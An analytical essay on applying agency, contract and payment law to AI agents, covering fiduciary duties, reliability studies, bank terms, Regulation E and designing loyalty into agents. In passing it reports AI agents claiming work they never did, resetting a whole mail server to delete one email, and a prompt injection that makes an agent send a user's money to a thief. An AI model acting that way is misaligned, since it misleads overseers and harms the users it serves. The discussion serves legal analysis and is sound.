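Agency law deals with pairs, each made up of a principal and a legal agent, and even a long chain of brokers and assistants is a series of such pairs. An AI agent may have four parties behind it. One company trains the model, another runs it on its servers, a third writes the system prompt and connects the tools, and the user types the request. The user cannot see or change most of this and has no contract with most of the companies. Cheong and colleagues conclude that none of these parties fits the role of legal agent on its own.

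Cheong and colleagues distinguish an AI agent from a bank's financial adviser, who also answers to several people, including an employer, a regulator and a client. They argue that an employer gives orders to a person who still does the thinking, whereas a provider shapes the AI agent's reasoning itself through training and filters. Outsiders can also interfere with that reasoning through prompt injection, whereas a seller can only bribe or persuade a human buyer.

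*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the argument, gives some examples. A person who asks ChatGPT to find cheap flights has no legal agent, because ChatGPT takes no action that affects a third party. A person who tells Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a seat for under $300 is at best a third party dealing with the airline. In another example, a fictional literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch a new author's book to hundreds of publishers. The author may well have a legal agent, but that agent would be the company rather than its AI agents.

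LitAI's software could not even be a subagent. A subagent must answer personally to the principal and must put the principal's interests above those of the legal agent who appointed it. Software has no assets to pay with, and the developer's instructions override the user's for safety and security reasons. The draft concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for LitAI to be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what its AI agents do. This is a large concession because it leaves room for duties on the provider.

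### Abilities that the duties presuppose

Cheong and colleagues examine the duties of loyalty, disclosure, obedience and care. Loyalty is difficult because a provider can build its own interests into the software, as the sponsored recommendations showed, and because an AI agent cannot reliably tell its user from a stranger. Disclosure requires a legal agent to know what it has done and why, but a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, and AI agents sometimes report work they have not done or misjudge what a task will cost.

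The duty of obedience requires a legal agent to follow lawful instructions but not unlawful ones. AI agents miss instructions more often as the number of constraints grows or the conversation gets longer, and people can fairly easily persuade them to act against their safety training. Cheong and colleagues cite a test in which reasoning models scored below 25% at following instructions about how to reason. That test measured how the models reasoned rather than how they acted, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI agent will respect a spending limit.

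### The duty of care without a profession

To apply the duty of care, a court has to know what level of competence is normal for the job. Professions spend decades working this out. Licensing exams set a minimum, and codes and peer review describe good practice. Judges in malpractice cases decide which mistakes a competent practitioner might still make, and insurers put a price on errors. A court can therefore tell that a title agent who issues a policy without getting a lender's release has fallen short of normal competence.

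Nobody has built such a standard for AI agents. Researchers design benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, to compare and improve models. As Cheong and colleagues point out, a court cannot learn from a good score what counts as competent conduct in a given job. An AI agent that handles 80% of simulated customer requests correctly may or may not have been careless when it sent a real customer the wrong refund. But courts also apply a standard of care to motorists, who have no professional body, so the lack of a profession for AI agents makes a standard vague rather than impossible.

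Cheong and colleagues add that AI agents make errors no competent person would make. One reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Another started background processes with no condition for stopping them, although it could correctly describe the danger when asked about it in the abstract.

### What the main reliability study found

The broadest evidence on this point is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton. It starts from the practice of aviation and nuclear engineering, where good average performance is not enough if failures are erratic or catastrophic. Cheong and colleagues rely on an early version, which covered 14 models released over 18 months. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a policy submission from Princeton University, reports that those results came from over 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 models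 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months up to mid-2026.

The researchers tested AI agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and changed bookings, and the researchers kept only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each AI agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked the AI agents how confident they were in their results.

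They then calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. If an AI agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in five out of five attempts scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from skill.

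Reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most AI agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the user's request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

Calibration improved noticeably. A well-calibrated AI agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. But an agent that is right in four cases out of five and reports 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which cases to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore separately measure discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence distinguishes the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA,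 where it got worse for some of the newest models.

Recent models also broke the airline's rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These findings come from two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and a language model judged the rule violations. The duty of care also does not require the same result every time, since a careful lawyer can lose a case that another would have won. The study is more relevant to how far a user can rely on past experience with an agent. If an AI agent with a low consistency score has paid the rent correctly eleven times, that record is weaker evidence about the twelfth payment than the same record would be for a human bookkeeper.

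### Why liability would not deter the software

Human legal agents have personal reasons to behave well. A disloyal broker can lose money, clients and a licence, and sometimes go to prison. An AI agent has no assets, income or reputation, so a judgment against it would not compensate anyone or deter misconduct. Cheong and colleagues also warn against engineering complete loyalty to the user as a substitute for deterrence. An AI agent that ignored its provider's safety rules whenever the user wished would be an "AI henchman" that helped with fraud as readily as with lawful tasks.

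A claimant who sues the companies instead has to show which of them caused the harm. The same bad output could come from careless testing, a risk the company knew about, or a deliberate trade-off to avoid something worse. An outsider without the internal logs and prompts can rarely tell which.

Some scholars would use respondeat superior ("let the master answer") to hold a company liable without proving it was at fault. Under this rule, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Courts consider whether the employee was doing assigned work, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether the employee had a private purpose. In the examples Cheong and colleagues give, the employer pays when a delivery driver is careless, or when a worker handling a heated complaint slams down some trays and injures the customer, but not when an angry driver shoots another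 motorist. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken seaman turned the valves on a drydock wall and caused a flood that damaged a ship. His employer was liable because such conduct by seamen was foreseeable.

Cheong and colleagues argue that these distinctions do not carry over, because AI agents do not get drunk or tired and have no private lives. This does not quite follow, because if an AI agent has no private purposes, a court could treat everything it does for a user as assigned work and hold the provider liable for all of it. That rule would be harsh but easy to apply. It is harder to decide which company counts as the employer, and whether that company should be liable when a prompt injection has made the AI agent act for a thief.

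### Kolt on incentives, monitoring and enforcement

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by combining agency law with the economics of delegation. Principals have traditionally controlled legal agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt thinks all three work poorly on software.

A company can pay its chief executive partly in shares so that she gains when the owners do, but an AI agent does not want shares. Developers could perhaps make one care about its own wealth, but as the philosopher Matthew Oliver observes in a passage Kolt quotes, this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives may also address the wrong problem, since a customer-service AI agent that misstates a company's policy usually lacks competence rather than motivation.

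AI agents would be hard to monitor even if they were slow and transparent, because people often adopt them to do a job better than a person could, and a person may not be able to judge the result reliably. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may have the same weaknesses, and users might trust the arrangement too much. Duties are also hard to enforce against AI agents because, as Cheong and colleagues describe, fines and disgrace have no effect on software. The principal can still dismiss an AI agent by switching it off, but this may be expensive if a business depends on it.

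Kolt's remedy rests on the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. For visibility, he proposes identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, real-time tracking, logs of what the agent does, and access to the underlying models for outside auditors. Visibility is easier to achieve with software than with people, because developers can make software record its actions automatically and researchers can experiment on it.

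Liability would fall on the companies and users best able to prevent the harm and pay for it. Kolt rejects a simple test of control, under which a company could escape liability by supervising its AI agents less. He would instead adapt the rule that makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising a legal agent. Agency law also holds agents with special skills to a higher standard. Kolt sees a risk that, if this standard applied to specialist AI agents, large companies might stick to general-purpose products and leave specialist ones to smaller companies with fewer resources to make them safe.

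Inclusivity means that AI agents should serve interests beyond the user's. This is the least developed part of the proposal, and it is in tension with the duty of loyalty. Kolt gives the example of one company whose AI agents bargain for both the buyer and the seller of the same product. Agency law permits this only if both sides consent, and he leaves open what should replace that rule when an AI product has millions of users.

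### What Cheong and colleagues would do instead

Cheong and colleagues propose legislation that divides duties among the companies in the supply chain. The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 similarly divides duties among advisers, broker-dealers and custodians, and the EU's AI Act sets different obligations for providers, deployers and distributors. Cheong and colleagues would also make claims easier to prove after a loss, by imposing strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for defined kinds of harm, or by shifting the burden of proof to a company that controls the evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive combines strict liability for defects with presumptions that help claimants who lack information.

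These rules would require better records, because companies now design their logs for debugging rather than for use in court. Cheong and colleagues want records to show who shaped the system at each stage, when a provider's rules overrode the user's instructions, and where the provider's incentives conflicted with the user's goals.

They also want companies to tell users plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary and owes them no loyalty. This would correct a false impression that the word "agent" encourages. But under Marks's approach, such a prominent warning could also help the provider avoid a fiduciary duty.

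### Whether the argument reaches providers

The argument succeeds against duties placed on software, but most of it fails against duties placed on companies. The point about deterrence fails completely for a large provider, which has assets, income and a reputation to lose. It still partly applies to a small developer with no money or a volunteer who publishes free code, and compulsory insurance might be needed in those cases.

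The missing abilities also matter less. An AI agent may not know why it recommended a hotel, but the provider knows whether the hotel pays it a commission. Cheong and colleagues themselves observe that, for software, a standard for judging a legal agent's conduct becomes a design specification that someone must write in advance. A provider can write it carelessly, for example by letting an AI agent issue refunds without a separate check on the amount, after tests had shown that wrong amounts were the most common violation. A court could call that negligent without deciding what a reasonable AI agent would have done. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot gave about bereavement fares. The tribunal did not have to treat the chatbot as a legal agent first.

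The spread of control across companies is a more serious obstacle. It supports Genasci Smith and colleagues' doubt that the common law would make the provider a legal agent, but a statute can name the company that owes the duty. If the loss began with another company's model, the deployer could pay the user and then recover the money from the developer. Control is much less divided when one company trains the model, runs it and offers it to the public, as OpenAI did with its Operator AI agent in 2025.

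### Which defects may fade

Only a legislature, not better models, could give software legal personality or assets. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that even an AI agent with legal personality would have divided loyalties, because several parties would still set its rules. Certifiers, insurers and courts could develop the missing standard of care over time. One starting point is Rabanser and colleagues' suggestion that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an AI agent leaves a pilot, and higher ones where no person reviews its work.

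Unreliability is the defect most likely to shrink. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that the failures they describe "may look different a year from now", and some already do. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports on five AI agents built on successive GPT-5 models, which each attempted the tasks in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, five more times. They passed 93% of the time, and the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. Cheong and colleagues had described models as overconfident, but these agents were underconfident. Their average stated confidence was only 32.1%, so they would have asked for help far more often than they needed it.

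AI agents still perform inconsistently on harder tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but passed only 12 of them every time. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026), which tests software engineering in unfamiliar code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and on all five runs for 15 of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks but on all five runs for only 9, so it solved more tasks less reliably. None of these tests involved paying bills or guarding passwords. Together they suggest that AI agents become consistent at work they have mastered but remain inconsistent at tasks near the limit of their ability, which users may be tempted to give them next.

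Repetition can also expose failures that aren't due to chance. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents three attempts at analytical tasks that required them to decide whether to proceed, divert or stop. Among the tasks where diverting was right, 11 of the 13 AI agents had none on which they got every decision correct in all three attempts, and the best AI agent did so on about 11% of these tasks. The law can deal with a failure this regular more easily than an erratic one, because the provider can find it before release and has little excuse for letting the AI agent make that kind of decision alone.

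## The case for leaving the matter to contract and payment law

If software cannot be a legal agent, perhaps it is only a tool, and the law already has rules for people who use tools. On this view, a user who sends an AI agent shopping is much like someone who sets up an automatic bid on an auction site. The user chose the tool and keeps what it buys, so the user pays. The provider owes whatever it promised in its terms of service. If the provider deceives users about its product, the FTC can act against it, as it did against DoNotPay. If a thief uses the user's card, payment law limits the user's loss.

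Leaving the matter to contract and payment law suits ordinary shopping fairly well. Most of what people buy online is cheap and returnable, and many users would probably rather have a free tool with few promises than pay a monthly fee for a loyal adviser. Contracts can also vary with the job. A provider that wants customers to trust its AI agent with mortgage payments can offer to refund any payment that goes to the wrong account, and a court could enforce that promise without deciding what loyalty means for software.

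### How software can bind its user

In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the US states, completed a model statute called the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). According to Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, 49 states have enacted it. The Act calls any program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it an "electronic agent". The term has nothing to do with fiduciary duty, and it covers an online shop's checkout page as well as an AI agent.

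Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official comments, the acts of a person's software are that person's acts. If a user tells an AI agent to keep an office supplied with printer ink, and the agent accepts an offer from a shop's ordering system overnight without anyone's knowledge, the user has bought the ink.

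The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act describe an electronic agent as a tool, and say that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. But the drafters recognized that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" in light of that change. They did not settle whether a program that a company runs on its own servers for a customer is the company's tool or the customer's.

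Section 10(2) lets a customer undo a transaction made in error if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. Stern and Greenwood consider this an important protection, and a provider cannot remove it by contract. They advise providers to let users review purchases before they become final. This satisfies the rule and supports an argument that a user who let a purchase stand has approved it.

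The rule may be narrower than they suggest, because it covers an error that an individual makes in dealing with another person's electronic agent. A shopper who types 100 instead of 1 into a shop's website, and gets no confirmation page, plainly qualifies. It is much less clear that the rule helps a user whose own AI agent ordered 100 mugs instead of the one requested, because the user made no error. If the shop did show a confirmation page, the AI agent had a chance to correct the order but confirmed it. The customer must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them, which is impossible with a flight already taken.

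The older contract doctrine of mistake is also hard to use. A person who was mistaken about a basic assumption can escape a contract if the mistake seriously hurts them and they did not bear the risk of it. They must also show either that the other side had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood imagine a customer who needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas, and whose AI agent books a trip to Paris, France. A French hotel would normally have no reason to know of the mistake, though it might if the agent had left a note that the guest was coming for the conference in Texas. Stern and Greenwood leave open whether people accept the risk of such mistakes just by using software known to make them.

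### Toolmaker or contractor

Contract law lets a provider choose how much to promise. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account of a 2025 workshop at Stanford Law School, sets out three models that Stern developed. The fiduciary is at one extreme, and the technology provider, which supplies a tool and leaves the user with all the risk, is at the other. The contractor is between them and has only the duties that its contract or scope of work defines.

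A contractor who fits a kitchen must follow the plans and do the work properly, but need not mention that another firm would have done it for less. An AI provider could similarly promise that its AI agent will stay under a spending limit and ask before buying anything nonrefundable, and agree to repay the user if it doesn't, which would give the user a fairly simple claim. But such a promise would not necessarily stop the provider from taking a secret commission. If the contract requires only a dishwasher under $700, a provider that delivers one has kept its promise, even if the manufacturer paid it to choose that model. A fiduciary would have to hand that payment over to the user.

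A provider that invokes the toolmaker model is asking to be treated as uninvolved in its users' transactions. That treatment suits a company that sells hammers, which has no further part in how customers use them. It suits the provider of a hosted AI agent less well, because the provider runs the software that chooses the goods in every purchase and can change the system prompt at any time without telling anyone.

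Providers also face liability to their own suppliers. Stern and Greenwood found that many companies that license language models put a great deal of liability on the businesses that build AI agents with them. Some demand one-way indemnities, under which the business covers the model company's losses but gets no such promise in return, and set no cap on the business's liability for certain claims. A small business that has signed such a contract has a strong reason to pass the risk on to its users.

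### Terms of service in 2026

The brokerage Robinhood (2026) lets customers connect an outside AI agent, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and have it trade shares. Its terms state, "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". Robinhood also disclaims any control, supervision or auditing of the agents. The *Agentic Trading overview* makes the customer responsible for monitoring positions and ensuring that the agent works as intended, but warns that its trading may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Robinhood does limit the potential damage by confining the agent's trades to a separate account.

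According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), the wording suggests that the user also answers for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the AI agent. A contract between a broker and its customer can settle which of them bears a loss, but it cannot bind a regulator or a prosecutor, and it does not decide what the AI agent's provider owes. A customer whose AI agent sells the wrong shares would then have to turn to the provider, which may also have disclaimed responsibility.

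Banks have been more hostile. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* relayed an Axios report that large US banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts, often because customers had shared their passwords in breach of the bank's terms. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes how three of the largest banks responded. Citi said it did not let third-party AI agents log in or make transactions. Bank of America limited their access until it could establish who was liable for the payments they authorised, and JPMorgan Chase said it would block them. The banks had also told regulators they were worried that AI agents might move customers' idle deposits to accounts that paid more interest.

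Citi (2026) then added a section on AI agents to its online user agreement in November. The section cautions customers against using them at all. If a customer gives an agent access, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised by the customer, even if it disobeyed instructions, and accepts no duty to investigate. Citi will treat the actions of anyone else who gets the password because it "leaked" from the agent the same way. The customer is responsible for errors and for actions beyond the authority given, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". That exception does not appear in the sentence on leaked passwords. The section does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

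Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force since 24 November, is milder. It lets the bank treat requests made through a third-party AI tool as if the customer had made them directly, and lets it block some tools. Customers who let another person into their accounts are also responsible for what that person does through Wells Fargo's own AI tools.

The banks have some reason for these rules. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* quotes Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, who built working AI agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish them from him. If a bank cannot tell a customer from the customer's AI agent, it can hardly check what the customer told the agent to do.

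### When a bank must refund a transfer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 gives American consumers rights that no agreement, including a bank's terms, can waive. Regulation E contains the detailed rules, which cover debit card payments and most electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, but not credit cards.

1. The customer reports the problem, normally within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. The bank has ten business days to investigate, or longer if it provisionally returns the money.
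2. The bank works out whether the transfer was an "error". The definition includes both an unauthorised transfer and an incorrect one.
3. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.
4. It does not count as unauthorised if the consumer furnished that person with the card, password or other means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person's transfers were no longer authorised.
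5. If the transfer was unauthorised, the consumer loses at most $50 after reporting a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft. Later reports raise the limit to $500, and a consumer who ignores a statement for more than 60 days may have to bear all the losses that follow.

The exception in step 4 is harsh. Someone who lends a nephew a debit card to withdraw $40 is liable for the full amount if he withdraws $400. Under the official commentary to the regulation, a consumer who gives a person access and some authority is responsible when that person exceeds that authority.

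An AI agent with a debit card number resembles the nephew, but Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court could conclude that the consumer started the transfer using a tool, so nobody else was involved and the transfer could not be unauthorised. Or it could treat the provider as the organisation that received access, and apply the rule about the nephew. Either way, the bank owes the customer nothing for an honest mistake. If an AI agent pays the electricity bill twice, the bank has carried out two valid instructions.

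In *New Reg E Liability*, a note for banks, Lande (2026) considers some ways around this. In his example, based on a real ordering mistake at McDonald's, an AI agent uses a customer's debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. The customer might argue that the provider obtained the card number by fraud, because it implied that the agent would not buy anything in such quantities. The commentary treats access obtained by fraud as unauthorised, but a provider whose product malfunctioned has not defrauded anyone. Lande adds that the customer would have to show that the purchase brought no benefit, which may be difficult if the nuggets arrived.

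The legal status of the software matters much more when a criminal is involved. Suppose a web page contains a prompt injection that makes an AI agent transfer $900 of a customer's money to a thief. Regulation E protects a customer if a thief obtains their password by deception and uses it, but generally not if the thief tricks them into sending the money. Here the thief deceived the AI agent and never held the password. If the thief is treated as having started the transfer, the bank must refund most of it, but if the AI agent started it as the customer's tool or delegate, the customer may lose all $900.

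Leaked passwords are an easier case. If a thief steals a password from an AI provider and empties the account, the customer has not furnished the thief with anything. Citi's term would make the customer responsible for this theft, but the Act's ban on waivers probably makes that term unenforceable. Under the commentary, a bank cannot increase a consumer's liability even for carelessness such as writing a PIN on the card. But a customer who reads Citi's agreement may well think there is no point in complaining.

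Regulation E also does not protect businesses. Citi's agreement covers sole proprietors and small firms as well as consumers, and wire transfers from business accounts generally fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. Under Article 4A, a bank can usually hold a customer to a payment that it verified in good faith using a commercially reasonable security procedure. Citi's customers agree in advance that its procedures are commercially reasonable. A plumber whose AI agent pays a false invoice from a business account therefore has less protection than if the agent had paid it from a personal account.

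### Credit card disputes

The Truth in Lending Act, which covers credit cards, protects consumers more in some respects. It caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, however late they report it. But a charge is authorised if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and a cardholder who typed the card number into an AI agent's settings will struggle to argue that the agent had none of these.

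The more useful right lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that did not arrive or were not what the merchant agreed to supply, and withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. The cardholder may also be able to raise against the issuer any claim that would succeed against the merchant, after trying to resolve it with the merchant. The statute generally limits such claims to purchases over $50, made in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home, and to the amount still unpaid. All of these rights depend on the merchant having done something wrong. If an AI agent orders a size 9 shoe for a user who asked for a size 7, and the shop sends a size 9, the shop has performed its contract.

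Card companies already offer more than the law requires for stolen cards, where the large networks promise that customers will usually pay nothing. An issuer could extend this promise to purchases in which an AI agent clearly departed from its instructions. The issuer would need to see those instructions, since otherwise any customer who regretted a purchase could blame the software. It could withdraw the cover whenever the claims became too expensive.

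### A $5,000 holiday

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives an example that none of these rules covers. A user asks an AI agent to plan a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's AI agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised the spending, and the merchants delivered what the user's agent ordered.

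Suppose the flights cost $2,400 and the user paid with a debit card. The user complains, and the bank finds that the card details were valid, the amount matched the airline's request, and the user had supplied the card number. Regulation E does not require the bank to refund the money. With a credit card, the user could file a dispute, but the airline would produce a booking for the dates on the ticket.

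The user then turns to the airline. Under UETA, it is difficult to deny a contract merely because software agreed to it. The user could argue mistake, but the airline had no reason to know that the family wanted a different weekend, unless the AI agent mentioned the right dates in a message. The bags give the user a slightly better argument, because the airline's software proposed the change. The user may have a claim for misrepresentation if that software misdescribed the new fare, but probably has no claim if it stated the terms accurately and the user's AI agent accepted them. State consumer-protection statutes would not help much either, since the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 blocks most such claims against airlines.

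The hotel has done nothing wrong. It never claimed to be on the beach, and the user may not have said how close to the beach the family wanted to be.

The user's remaining claim is against the provider. If the provider's terms follow the toolmaker model, it will answer that the user agreed to bear the risk. The user could sue for negligence, but many states bar negligence claims between parties to a contract for purely financial losses. If the provider had promised, as a contractor might, to check dates before any nonrefundable purchase, the user could recover the $2,400 for breach. The promise would probably not cover the hotel, because nobody can say exactly how far from the beach is too far.

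Wagman reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. The wallet's terms leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve existing card dispute rights. Approval would give the user a chance to notice an error, such as a booking for the wrong weekend, but would also make the purchase harder to disown later. Wagman expects such approvals to disappear, arguing that an AI agent that needs them every time is only "a faster checkout button".

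### Whether the disclaimers would hold

A provider cannot disclaim fiduciary duties by calling itself a toolmaker when the arrangement has the structure of agency. DeMott cites *EBC I v. Goldman, Sachs & Co.* (2005), in which New York's highest court held that a fiduciary duty comes from the parties' relationship and does not depend on their contract alone.

An AI agent that shops for its user has much of this structure. The user can change the instructions halfway through or revoke access, and the purchases bind the user. But the user controls the software, not the company that provides it, so Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that the common law would apply to the provider. Their doubt seems well founded for a company that only licenses software, but weaker for one that agrees to arrange a customer's travel, takes instructions throughout the job and uses an AI agent to do the work. A travel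 agency could not escape its duties by replacing its staff with software, and it is hard to see why a new company offering the same service should be able to avoid them.

Even where agency law applies, it may not govern everything the provider does. DeMott gives the example of a stockbroker who lends a client money to buy shares. If the shares fall and the broker sells them to recover the loan, the broker is acting as a creditor and owes the client no loyalty in that matter. A provider that offered credit at checkout could likewise act as a creditor when collecting the debt. But a duty to disclose may begin before the agency relationship does. In *Martin v. Heinold Commodities* (1994), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a commodities broker had to explain its complicated fees to prospective clients because they could not easily learn about them elsewhere. A provider whose AI agent earns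 commissions from shops could similarly have to explain those commissions to people who are signing up.

Uncertainty about whether a disclaimer is valid favours the provider. Few users will go to court over a $2,400 holiday to find out, and most will assume that it is. The AI AGENT Act would deal with this by making its duties impossible to waive.

### Putting the loss on whoever could most cheaply prevent it

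Wagman wants the rule set before disputes arise, and suggests charging each loss to whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. The idea is common in the economics of accident law, and card payments are a precedent. When chip cards were replacing magnetic stripes, the card industry made whichever party had not adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade. Clear rules also let insurers price the risk.

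In the holiday example, the test points to different parties for different faults. The provider could have made its AI agent compare the dates with the request before buying a nonrefundable ticket, at almost no cost per booking. The airline could have made the removal of the bags obvious. The user could have mentioned the beach. The bank could have done little, since the payments looked normal. For a prompt injection, the provider is again usually best placed to prevent the loss, although a bank may be able to stop an unusual transfer to a new recipient.

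This division is more sensible than putting every loss on the user, who often cannot inspect the model, the system prompt or the merchant's software. It is also more expensive to administer. The rule for chip cards worked because it depended on a simple fact, whether a bank or shop had adopted the chip. Deciding whether an instruction was clear enough takes judgment, and someone would have to do it for thousands of small disputes. A workable version would probably need equally simple triggers. For instance, a provider might bear the loss when its agent exceeds a written limit, and a merchant might bear it for changing the terms after the agent has accepted them. Users would still bear the losses from vague requests, which at least gives them a reason to be specific.

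The companies involved may not agree on such a rule by themselves. Wagman thinks private standards work well for identifying AI agents and passing payments between systems, because everyone gains from compatibility, but badly for liability, because every company would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. The banks' new terms show who bears the loss when each company writes its own terms.

Rules for allocating losses cannot fully address conflicts of interest. If a provider steers a family to an adequate hotel that pays the provider a commission, the family may never learn that it suffered a loss. OpenAI was not taking a share of Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects business models to change and calls for an enforceable duty of loyalty alongside the liability rules.

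## The case for writing the duties into the AI agent's design

Liability rules apply after a loss, and only if someone notices it. A provider could instead try to prevent the loss by building an AI agent that behaves as a loyal legal agent would. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Riedl and Desai, a computer scientist and a law professor at Georgia Tech, proposed this for AI agents that shop online. They expanded the argument in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), published in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal.

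Desai and Riedl agree with Cheong and colleagues that software cannot consent to be a legal agent and that penalties do not deter it, but they draw a more practical conclusion. They think engineers should read agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", because courts have spent centuries learning how people who act for others go wrong. Engineers can use that knowledge whoever turns out to be liable. Desai and Riedl still want companies to answer for their products, and they warn that if software were treated as a legal agent, companies could blame it, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

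### Filling the gaps in instructions

Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant can send it by FedEx for $150, UPS for $100 or the US Postal Service for $75, and chooses FedEx. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because the boss stressed the urgency and set no price limit. Lawyers call this implied authority, which also lets a driver on a long delivery buy petrol. It means the boss must repay the $150. If the boss had set a limit of $100, the assistant might have had to pay the other $50.

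Engineers have a similar problem, because they can rarely state an objective completely. A chess program that can only move pieces will try to win within the rules. If it could also act beyond the board, it might win by distracting its opponent and making an illegal move, which its programmer never wanted. Value alignment is the attempt to make software respect people's values when its stated objective is incomplete. Developers of language models do this partly by training the model on examples of good responses, then rewarding it for responses that human raters or another model rank highly. Most aim to make the model helpful, honest and harmless.

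This training gives a model a good general sense of what people want, but implied authority depends on what a particular principal wants. OpenAI's Operator once bought a journalist a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking first. Bird flu had made eggs expensive, and Riedl and Desai point out that the right choice between overpaying and going without was not obvious. A human shopper would probably have phoned to ask. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that agency law sometimes requires a legal agent to ask for clarification, and engineers can build the same duty into an AI agent.

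Desai and Riedl would have the AI agent explain its plan before taking any action it cannot reverse. In the parcel example, it would tell the user that it intended to pay FedEx $150 because the request was urgent and had no price limit. The user could then approve the plan or set a limit. Desai and Riedl also call for research on when an AI agent should ask before acting.

Cheong and colleagues described how unreliable a model's explanations are. That matters less when an AI agent explains a plan than when it excuses something it has already done, because the user can judge the plan's carrier and price without relying on the explanation. But an agent that chose FedEx because FedEx paid its provider a commission could give exactly the same explanation.

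### Why loyalty needs separate training

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent finds one with every feature the user wanted and pays $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300. The agent has been helpful in the usual sense of following instructions, and it has caused no obvious harm, but the user is $50 worse off and has no reason to suspect it. Desai and Riedl therefore want developers to train for loyalty as a separate value, so that the agent follows the user's instructions and, within them, seeks the user's benefit.

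Riedl and Desai consider two reasons why an AI agent might choose a more expensive shop. The provider may have a commission deal with the shop, or the shop may have promised to help end animal cruelty, which matches values the model learned in training. They regard both choices as disloyal. In the second case nobody profits improperly, but the developer has used the customer's money to promote its own idea of harmlessness.

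A hidden system prompt can produce the same result without any fault in the model. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranked instructions from the platform and from developers above those from users. In one of its examples, a customer asks the AI agent of a shop called Acme for a competitor's product, and the approved response is to decline and offer Acme's similar products. That is proper for a seller's representative. But if a company put the same instruction into an AI agent that it offered to shoppers as their own, the AI agent would be working against them, and they could not see why. Training the model to follow instructions more faithfully would make this worse.

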